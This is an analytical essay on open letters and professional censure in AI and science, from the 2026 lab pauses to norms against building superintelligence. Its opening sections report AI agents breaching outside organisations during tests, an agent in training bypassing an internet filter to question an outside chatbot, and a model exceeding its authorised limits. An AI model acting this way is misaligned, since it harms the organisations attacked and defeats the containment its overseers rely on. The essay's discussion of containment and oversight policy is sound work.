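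On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies then halted some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) used to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run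 until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but had to pause again that month. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. By 28 September, OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release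 of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* came before all these announcements, so it could have influenced them, whereas Springer's dates rule out any influence by the criminality letter. But OpenAI had a more urgent reason to pause, because its agents had just attacked another company and it needed to prevent a repeat. *Pacing the Frontier* had not called for a pause. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had signed it and presumably had a say in the company's decisions. The attack may have persuaded the same people both to sign and to stop the training, though some of them may have supported the letter before they knew about the attack, since collecting more than a thousand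 signatures usually takes longer than a day.

The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press attributed the September pause to different incidents, but neither mentioned a letter as the cause. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

Governments had also begun to apply pressure before the pauses. In June Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI with a 60-day deadline that expired on 1 August, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet senior White House officials that week, according to the Financial Express. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability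 to shut down their models. An investigation gives a company a strong incentive to look careful, but none of these reports describes a government order to pause, and Trump publicly opposed slowing the industry.

The July letter probably had more influence on what the companies promised next. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay whose title repeats the letter's phrase. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and called for industry coordination and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. ANI reported that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Amodei might have made the same commitment without the letter, but he and Altman could now use a phrase that more than a thousand of the industry's employees had already endorsed.

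### The October letter on containment

In October 2026 more than 200 AI and cybersecurity researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for stronger rules to keep AI models contained. An item on the Russian platform MirTesen later put the number at 400 scientists from 34 countries. By this time OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the researchers want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to air-gap those models, which means physically disconnecting them from the internet. They also want companies to be required to report containment failures to a new international body, which would record the failures and set security standards. The researchers were responding to particular incidents, but they asked for rules for every developer of such models,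 so their letter is a general appeal.

Air-gapping would be a strong protection during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a software flaw, and a computer with no internet connection offers no such route. Tests without internet access are less realistic, but developers can simulate websites and company networks. Air-gapping released models is much harder, because most customers reach them over the internet. If the rule covered released models, companies could sell them only to customers who ran them on isolated computers.

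The demand for compulsory reporting seems better suited to what went wrong. Hugging Face told the public about the July attack four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably behind it, and Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned tests that had begun in April. OpenAI might have learned of the earlier failures at Anthropic from a shared record, if Anthropic had noticed them in time. But governments would have to impose the requirement, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that might hinder innovation and has promoted a voluntary code of conduct instead.

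## What made some censures effective

The table lists the cases by date. "Letter" covers any public statement or campaign, and a dash means the column does not apply or nobody has given the information.

| Target | Addressee | Signatories | Demand | Outcome | Outcome before the letter? | Stated ground | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford orientation study, 2017 | Stanford and the media | 2 advocacy groups | Debunk the study | Journal reviewed its ethics, then published it | No | It passed the review | Paper, data and code |
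| KAIST weapons centre, 2018 | KAIST's president | 56 | A promise not to build autonomous weapons | He gave the promise | No | KAIST had never planned them | The centre and its partnership |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | – | About 3,000 | None; a pledge to stay away | Journal launched | No | It could "co-exist" with free outlets | The journal |
| DNA and face papers on Chinese minorities, to 2025 | Publishers | Moreau and a few others | Retraction | At least 33 retractions | No | Doubts about consent or approval | Many of the papers, some with warnings |
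| Harrisburg criminality paper, 2020 | Springer | 2,435 | Withdraw the offer to publish; two wider demands | Editor rejected the paper | Yes, by Springer's dates | Failed peer review | No public version |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | – | 360 | None | Hugging Face blocked downloads | Yes | Harm outweighed openness | Copies and the dataset |
| Models beyond GPT-4, 2023 | AI labs and governments | 31,810 | Six-month pause | No major developer paused | – | – | All the models |
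| Zurich experiment on Reddit, 2025 | University of Zurich | The forum's moderators | Prevent publication | Researchers dropped the paper | No | Their "own accord" | Copies of the draft |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety reports, 2025 | Google DeepMind's chief executive | 63 legislators | Timetable for reports; names of testers | Google named some testers | Reports before, names after | Google was keeping its commitments | The model |
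| Superintelligence, 2025 | – | 134,015 | Prohibition | No government enacted one | – | – | – |
| US limits on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | US government | 42 | End the limits | Anthropic released a successor; link unclear | No | – | – |
| Military use of models, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 | Resist pressure to loosen limits | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Pace of AI research, July 2026 | US government | 1,134 on the first day | Tools for slowing down | Companies paused some work | No | Security failures | Most models |
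| Containment of AI models, October 2026 | Developers and governments | More than 200 | Air-gapping and compulsory reporting | Too early to tell | OpenAI had already paused | – | – |

### Stopping, punishing, deterring and stating a norm

A censure can stop a piece of work, punish the people who did it, deter others from similar work, or state a norm that people can appeal to later.

The censures most likely to have stopped work are those against KAIST and the Zurich experiment, and Moreau's complaints, because in each case the critics got much of what they wanted after asking for it. Even so, KAIST may have given up nothing. Springer and Hugging Face acted before the letters about Harrisburg and GPT-4chan appeared, so those letters are weak evidence that a formal censure can stop anything.

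Few signatories asked for anyone to be punished, and the table lists few punishments. Kilcher kept working in open-source AI, and the University of Zurich formally warned someone it has never named. Retraction can hurt authors even when the editor only wants to correct the record. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, explains in Quillette's *When Do Scholarly Retractions Become a Form of Censorship?* (2025) that about two-thirds of retractions arise from misconduct, so researchers see them as a stigma. He cites a 2013 study which found that after a retraction, the author's earlier papers each lost an average of 6.9% of their citations per year, compared with similar papers. There was no such loss when authors reported the error themselves. An author who thinks the critics are right therefore has a good reason to withdraw the paper before the editor does.

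Deterrence is hard to observe because researchers rarely announce that they have abandoned an idea. The letter about Harrisburg did not prevent similar papers in 2023 and 2024. Few people seem to have copied GPT-4chan at first, but that may be because few wanted to. Moreau's campaign probably deterred more, because publishers changed their rules, and those rules also apply to authors who have never heard of him.

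Signatories can state a norm without anyone's cooperation, so the letters about Harrisburg and GPT-4chan may have succeeded in stating one and in deterring others, despite their timing. But the GPT-4chan statement was too vague for people to tell how to follow its norm, which made the norm less useful.

### Testing the conditions for success

A censure is more likely to work when one body can decide the matter. An editor at Springer or the staff of Hugging Face could act alone, whereas a six-month pause needed every leading developer to agree. But that body can still refuse, as Wiley did when it chose not to retract the Dalian face paper. Critics can also sometimes succeed without such a body. In the Zurich case, the ethics committee had no legal power to stop publication, but the researchers still decided not to publish.

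More of the cases in the table fit the explanation that censures worked when the target had little to lose by yielding. Shin only had to make a promise, Hugging Face gave up downloads of one free model, and Springer turned down a paper it had not yet published. By contrast, Springer Nature would have lost subscription income from its new journal, and a frontier developer that paused might have lost its lead. Retracting even an old paper can lead to a lawsuit. Oransky describes a case in which researchers sued the publisher of a journal that had retracted three of their papers on abortion in 2024, one of which opponents of the abortion pill mifepristone had cited in court.

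For published papers, a provable breach of procedure seems to matter most. It was the ground for retracting the mugshot paper and for most of the retractions that Moreau obtained. The abortion papers suggest that public pressure can lead an editor to review a paper, which can then be retracted if the review finds a breach. Oransky considered some of the complaints about those papers legitimate, but nobody had raised them prominently before the papers became politically important, and he doubted that the journal would otherwise have reviewed the papers. The drawback is that an unpopular paper may be retracted for a fault that nobody looks for in a popular one.

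Of the targets in the table, only KAIST clearly depended on the people who signed against it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had more leverage but did not use it, so the table has no second test of whether leverage makes a censure effective.

Early outcry came before the decisions about Harrisburg and GPT-4chan, and the best evidence that such outcry matters comes from the life sciences. Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, examined 497 papers with suspicious data, mostly images that seemed altered or reused. In 2012 he publicised 274 of them on an anonymous blog, until legal threats forced him to close it. He had collected the other 223 in the same way but never publicised them. His informants had complained to the journals about both groups. By the end of 2013, the journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the publicised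 papers and 3.1% of the others.

This is close to an experiment, because legal threats, not the quality of the papers, determined which ones Brookes publicised. The publicised papers were almost three years newer on average, and journals had a few more months to deal with some of them, but these differences seem too small to explain a sevenfold gap. Brookes also could not release the list of papers for others to check. His blog posts contained detailed evidence and no signatures, so the result is better evidence for early, specific public criticism than for open letters. Even that kind of criticism usually fails to produce a correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, of which journals had corrected only 21.5%.

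Agreement among experts presumably makes a gatekeeper more confident, but a list of signatures can exaggerate how much the signatories agree. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had expected a six-month pause, and they signed mainly to get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The sample was small and self-selected, and the paper was coursework without peer review, but the interviewees had approved how it presented their views.

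The number of signatures explains very little about why some censures worked. The two longest lists, with 134,015 and 31,810 names, produced neither a prohibition nor a pause, while 56 people got a promise from KAIST, and Moreau and a few colleagues got dozens of retractions. The largest letters also made the largest demands, so extra signatures may still have helped. But Heskes points out in *Open letter* that more cautious wording attracts more signatories, so organisers can lengthen a list by weakening its claims. The count can also be doubtful. Struckman and Kupiec credited the pause letter with over 50,000 signatures in its first two months, well above the figure in the table.

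### Invalid work and dangerous work

It is easier to censure work for being invalid than for being dangerous. Critics condemned the Harrisburg software largely because it could not do what the university claimed, whereas the people who signed the pause letter were worried about systems that would work.

When critics say a result is wrong, an editor can check the claim, and unreliable findings are a recognised ground for retraction. Experts are also more likely to agree with them, and retracting the paper loses no useful discovery. Critics of dangerous work have to predict what other people will do with it. The better the method works, the stronger their warning becomes, but the harder it is to call the findings unreliable. People who would misuse the method may also learn from the letter that it is worth copying. The researchers can reply, as Kosinski and Wang did, that they published to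 warn the public.

*Hidden*, an article on transparency in research, accepts that journals may sometimes retract papers with dangerous implications, especially if there are serious doubts about the methods or conclusions. Its example is the *Lancet*'s retraction of the paper in which Wakefield and colleagues claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. That claim was dangerous because it was false, so the example does not help an editor with a sound paper that people could misuse. A better model may be the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which in 2017 added an editor's note to a decades-old letter that opioid makers had used to promote painkillers. As Quillette notes, the journal did not claim that the letter was wrong. A note like this warns readers but leaves the paper available, so it does little if the danger lies in the method itself.

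Campaigners against dangerous work have therefore done best when they could also show another fault, as Moreau did with missing consent or approval.

Signatures are least useful when a paper is easiest to censure, because an experiment like Bowyer's shows that a method fails however many people sign. *Scientific petitions and open letters in the era of covid-19* accepts petitions on ethics and injustice but argues that they do damage when people use them to prove or disprove a scientific position. The best defence of such letters is that they get evidence noticed. Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* (2020) describes academics using them to draw attention amid the large number of pandemic papers. One of these letters, the John Snow memorandum, had more than 6,900 signatories.

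### How signatures spread

Two equally unpopular papers can attract letters with very different numbers of signatures. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how this can happen. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining them begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices between two options.

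Suppose 100 researchers dislike a paper. One will sign a letter against it alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99 earlier signatures. Each signature is enough to prompt the next, so all 100 sign. If the second researcher needs two earlier signatures instead of one, nobody will sign second and the letter ends with one name, although the average number of earlier signatures needed has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

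In general, let S(t) be the number of signatures after round t, and F(n) the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Then

S(t + 1) = F(S(t))

and signing stops when F(S) = S. In the first group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on up to F(99) = 100. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so signing stops at once. Granovetter found a similar jump when the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people join, and if it is just over, nearly everybody does.

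Organisers can get past such a gap by collecting names before the launch. In the second group, one extra name would be enough, because two signatures would bring in both people with threshold 2, and the rest would follow. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter.

Some names also count for more than others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join once half of a crowd of 100 has done so, and 48 have. He knows 20 of the crowd, including 15 who have joined, and gives each friend double weight. To him, the share who have joined is

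(15 × 2 + 33) / (20 × 2 + 80) = 63 / 120 = 52.5%

so he joins as well. Hinton's or Bengio's signature may carry extra weight in a similar way, though the example concerns friends, not famous people.

The more people risk by signing, the more signatures they want to see first. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would, and junior researchers are probably just as cautious about letters. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *What Scientists Should Know About Writing Open Letters* (2023) warns signatories that critics may search the web for anything to use against them. Signing anonymously, as 267 people did for *Pacing the Frontier*, reduces this risk, but an anonymous signature probably does less to encourage others to sign.

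People can respond to the number of signatories only if they can see it. Before a letter appears, a hundred researchers may each disapprove of a paper and think they are alone. A public list makes their disapproval common knowledge, as Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would. A short list is poor evidence that a field approves of something, since 99 people in the second group disliked the paper but did not sign.

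Studies of petitions to the British government show that early signatures matter. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, 2013) followed 20,000 petitions and found that more than 99% failed to reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response. Their fate was "virtually set" after 24 hours. According to *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014), petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had needed an average of 3,000 in the first ten hours.

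Luck does not fully explain which petitions succeed. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) compared 59 successful petitions with 3,623 unsuccessful ones. Of the successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on the second day than on the first, compared with 38% of the others, which suggests that people were more inclined to share them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) also found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to small gaps. Somebody who signs on impulse can keep a letter going. All these studies explain how petitions gain support or signatures, but not whether signatures change a decision.

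### Few cases and no controls

The table has 14 rows for testing six conditions, several of which tend to occur together. KAIST met at least four of them, and comparing rows in the table cannot show which conditions mattered.

The cases are also not a fair sample, because people remember them for the attention they received. The press doesn't cover most failed petitions or most private successes. There is no control case either, such as a paper like the Harrisburg one that nobody protested.

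No study seems to have measured whether open letters change what editors or AI companies do. Research has looked more at how people write them. *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, for example, analyses nine climate letters and 13 interviews with the academics behind them, who used scholarly practices such as peer review.

An experiment on protest is only loosely comparable. More than 2,800 American adults read an article about a demonstration against offshore drilling, and their views on drilling did not depend on whether they thought scientists had joined or endorsed it, according to Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*. Editors may react differently, since they know the field and have rules to apply. Retractions under public pressure are too rare to support general conclusions about retraction. Oransky writes that the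 vast majority of the roughly 58,000 retractions in his organisation's database have nothing to do with ideological controversies.

### The costs of a censure

The organisers of a letter cannot control everyone who joins in. In 2017 *Third World Quarterly* withdrew an essay defending colonialism after its editor received credible threats of violence, although the publisher had confirmed that the essay passed peer review. Nobody should count that withdrawal as a successful censure. Critics can at least choose their targets carefully. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) took their examples of bad practice from their own papers and from established researchers, because junior students could suffer for being named and could not reply on equal terms. By that standard, Google and KAIST were fairer targets than an individual YouTuber.

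Censures may also frighten researchers away from legitimate questions. Oransky gives the example of a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* which claimed that women in science did better with male mentors than with female ones. Its authors retracted it after online criticism. The editors insisted that discomfort with a conclusion is no reason to retract, and pointed to flaws such as treating co-authorship as mentorship. Outsiders can hardly tell how much the criticism influenced the retraction. Critics have reason to be afraid too. Oransky thinks the whistleblowers and amateur investigators who report bad papers, often at the risk of a lawsuit, have the best grounds for saying they are censored. He would like to see about ten times as many retractions.

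A letter can also draw attention to the work it condemns. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) examined retracted papers (3,851 of them, according to the preprint) and found that public attention to most had run out by the time publishers retracted them. A late censure therefore does little to limit the spread and may revive interest. Withdrawal can also feed suspicion. Oransky recalls a 2021 preprint that greatly overstated the risk of heart disease from covid-19 vaccines. The researchers withdrew it and apologised, but a podcast still repeated the claim to twenty million listeners, and some conspiracy theorists treated the episode as evidence of censorship.

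This objection is weaker when the makers have already sought publicity. Harrisburg had issued a press release, and Kilcher had a large audience on YouTube. The objection is stronger for an obscure paper whose method others could use. Critics would do better to report such a paper privately first.

### Formal routes

Some disputes do not call for a retraction. *When retraction replaces rebuttal* defends critics of "parental alienation", the idea that one parent can turn a child against the other. It accepts organised requests for retraction over fabricated data or hidden conflicts of interest, but not over interpretation. In an example from its *Correction*, opponents of a 2020 study published a counter-study while also asking for the original to be retracted. With both studies available, readers can compare them.

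Machine learning conferences offer little room for such exchanges. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the largest conferences, unlike journals, cannot force authors to retract a paper or attach a correction. Critics turn instead to social media for what Schaeffer and colleagues call "digital frontier justice", where a large following can count for more than good evidence. Even serious problems are hard to find there. One author of Doc2Vec, a method with nearly 14,000 citations, has publicly said that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from scattered comments.

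Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would accept only rigorous criticism of a paper's important claims, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the criticism to the paper. The track would also protect authors from bad refutations. Critics of a method for defending image classifiers recently had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

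NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track. That track and the one at ICML, another large conference, already publish criticism of general practices. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, classified about three-quarters of 191 position papers as proposals to adjust an existing practice. Refutations of a particular paper are harder to publish, partly because reviewers may not care about the original or may have ties to its authors.

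NeurIPS has since adopted a narrower measure, a track at its December 2026 meeting for papers that test whether published results can be reproduced. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explicitly welcomes reports of failed reproductions. A separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, must accept each paper first. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and limits it to work published since 2025.

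If the mugshot paper had appeared at a conference, a refutations track would have suited it, because Bowyer's team could expose the problem with a simple classifier. But peer review takes months, too slow for a case like GPT-4chan, which Hugging Face blocked four days after Kilcher's video came out. A refutations track also could not have dealt with Kilcher's bots or the Zurich team's invented identities, because people objected more to the researchers' conduct than to their results. It also would not help when a method is dangerous because it works, since a careful reproduction will confirm that it works.

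## Whether the same pattern could apply to superintelligence work

Most of the petitions and open letters so far have condemned a finished paper or model. Some people who fear superintelligence want to act much earlier and against a whole line of work. They want it to be shameful for anyone in the profession to help build a system that nobody can control, as it already is for a doctor to experiment on patients without their consent.

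### The case for making the work shameful

Katja Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, made an early version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI down without examining the idea. The measures she listed included public reproof, stigmatising risky actions, and helping researchers stop together if they think their work could kill everyone. She expected broad condemnation to affect many separate decisions without a treaty, from the jobs people accept to the laws their governments pass. As an example of a social norm, she pointed out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street because it would be strange, although many people find them attractive.

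The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023), in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, went much further. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He expected a strong stigma to affect AI companies through their staff, investors, suppliers and the law. AI researchers are used to prestige rather than hatred, he argued, and can find well-paid work elsewhere in computing. Investors would treat AI like tobacco or gambling, and suppliers of chips, cloud computing and legal services would worry about their own reputations. Legislators would find a ban easier to pass, as they did with human cloning after the public turned against it in the 1990s. Miller took no position in 2023 on whether such a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the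 people working*.

The strongest version of the argument is that persuading some researchers could be enough. Training the most capable models takes unusually skilled people, and a developer that lost enough of them would fall behind however much money it had. Those who stayed would find fewer outside collaborators, and universities might stop treating a job there as a success for their graduates. Geoff Ralston's *Stop!* (November 2026) asked each researcher to "just walk away" from building advanced AI.

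History gives the idea some support. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they forget the weapons that nobody built. However, many projects ended because of cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic infighting, and he attributes only a few of the decisions to moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure.

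Shame would have to outweigh the rewards of building, and Grace's simple model of a race lets us calculate by how much. Two developers each decide whether to build. A developer loses one unit by building. A developer that builds alone takes ten units from the other if the world survives. If anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose ten units. The table gives a developer's expected result.

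| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's example, *p* is 50%, and each developer does best by copying the other. Under the same formulas, building is always the better choice if *p* is below 45% and never the better choice if *p* is above 90%.

If shame adds a penalty to the cost of building, then when *p* is 50%, a penalty of just over four units is enough to make a developer hold back whatever the other does. When *p* is 10%, the penalty must exceed eight units, or eight times the cost of building. If only one developer feels the shame, the other also holds back at 50%, because building alone loses it one unit on average. At 10% the other builds, and the ashamed developer loses ten units. The numbers are invented and real developers do not know *p*, but the model shows that a stigma confined to one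 country could either end the race or make that country lose it, depending on how dangerous the other side thinks the technology is.

### How a norm takes hold

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for people or states with a given identity, such as doctors, soldiers or democracies. It divides the life of a successful norm into three stages.

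In the first stage, emergence, campaigners try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. They usually work through an organisation that gives them publicity and access to governments. If about a third of the world's states adopt the norm, it may reach a tipping point. Which states adopt it also matters, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical ones. A cascade follows, in which other governments join even without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and belong with their peers. In the final stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Laws, bureaucracies and professional training then keep it in place.

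Their example of a fast cascade is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported it, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

A norm against building superintelligence is still in the first stage, with campaigners, organisations and several large petitions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti thinks that only governments can remove the danger and that slowing development would do nothing. No state seems to have adopted a prohibition yet. The critical states are those with the leading developers, above all the United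 States and China, because other governments could ban superintelligence without stopping anyone who is close to building it.

Many people in the profession now accept that the danger is real but not that the work is wrong. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, several colleagues publicly endorsed his warning while staying at the company. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians responding with calls for new safety rules. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover'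 of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. AI researchers can give such warnings and keep their jobs and standing, whereas a surgeon who said publicly that an operation might kill the patient's whole family, and then carried on operating, would lose his licence.

### Gene-edited babies and mirror life

Biologists have tried to enforce such norms twice in recent years. In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, and twin girls had already been born from the edited embryos. The day after the news broke, more than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an online statement. The university dismissed him in January 2019,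 after investigators found that he had forged ethics documents. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

The scientists' statement could not undo the births, but it was backed by existing standards. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to attempt such a pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it, and Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos. He Jiankui had clearly violated both. He also needed a hospital and a university, and a government was ready to punish him. Grace cites heritable gene editing as a technology that countries barely pursue despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it.

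The norm had not stopped He, however. He worked largely in secret, and several foreign scientists who knew about his plans did not report them. Commercial interest has also returned. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

The other case is closer to the proposal about superintelligence, because scientists acted before anybody had built the thing they feared. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The 38 signatories thought it was at least a decade away.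 They recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but they wanted to allow work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. Some of them, including Kate Adamala, gave up their own work towards mirror cells.

Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagree about which work should be allowed, for example whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium since the warning, but nobody was expected to be able to by now, so this is weak evidence that the norm works.

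The biologists gave up very little money. No company was selling early versions of mirror bacteria, and the most promising uses did not require a living mirror cell. In AI, each step towards more capable systems yields a product people will pay for. Maas identifies this as one of the main reasons to expect less restraint in AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they were long and uncertain, with nothing useful to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He found these features absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike has probably grown since he wrote that in 2022, but the products have also become far more valuable.

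### Applying the conditions for success

The Harrisburg paper had been submitted to a Springer series, so the series editor could reject it. Frontier developers often do not publish how they train their models. If a conference refused papers on AI that improves itself, the developers would lose some academic credit but keep the method. Real power over a training run lies with the company's leaders, its chip and computing suppliers, and governments. Suppliers earn money from the work, so they are unlikely to block it unless staying involved would cost them more than withdrawing.

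Blame is also hard to assign. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, include people who work on training runs, but also recruiters, product managers, a network engineer and a labour economist. An engineer who makes chips communicate faster has helped to build whatever the company trains next, but can truthfully claim never to have worked on superintelligence. He Jiankui, by contrast, led the experiment for which he was condemned. A censure therefore works better against the executives who approve a project than against everyone who contributes to it.

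There is also no agreed test for what counts as superintelligence work. The usual definitions describe what the finished system could do, which nobody knows until training ends. The same training run may produce both a better coding assistant and a step towards an uncontrollable system. Campaigners could instead accuse a company of breaking its own safety rules, which would give them the kind of provable breach that helped Moreau. But a company can change its rules, or write them loosely enough that it never breaks them.

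KAIST's president could end a boycott with a promise that required almost no sacrifice, but a frontier developer would have to give up its main product. According to NDTV, the developers believe that the winner takes everything and doubt that their rivals could be trusted with the result. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this reasoning is too convenient. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is purely one of coordination and that they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

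The usual reply to Irving is that developers in other countries would carry on. Ralston answers that there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". Des Browne (2026), the former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Both answers are persuasive if foreign leaders agree about the danger, as in the version of Grace's model with a 50% risk, but weak if those leaders think the risk is small or that their own engineers can manage it. For that case, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* from *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that a coalition of major powers warn that it would defend itself against any attempt to build superintelligence. Professional shame could at most help persuade governments to adopt this kind of military deterrence.

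### How far researchers agree

A censure needs broad agreement within the profession. The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered the question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The median is close to the 5 to 10% that Grace cited in 2022.

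These estimates show that concern is not confined to a fringe, but they do not measure whether researchers think the work is wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may want a worldwide ban, or may think the benefits justify it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked directly about opposition to work on autonomous weapons. Of the 524 respondents, all of whom had published at leading machine learning conferences, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6% for military logistics software. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

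The KAIST boycott relied on that sort of agreement. People who want a norm about superintelligence can take some encouragement from the same survey, in which 68% thought that AI safety deserved more priority and 59% supported reviewing work for possible harm before publication. But someone who wants more safety research can still join a frontier developer to do it.

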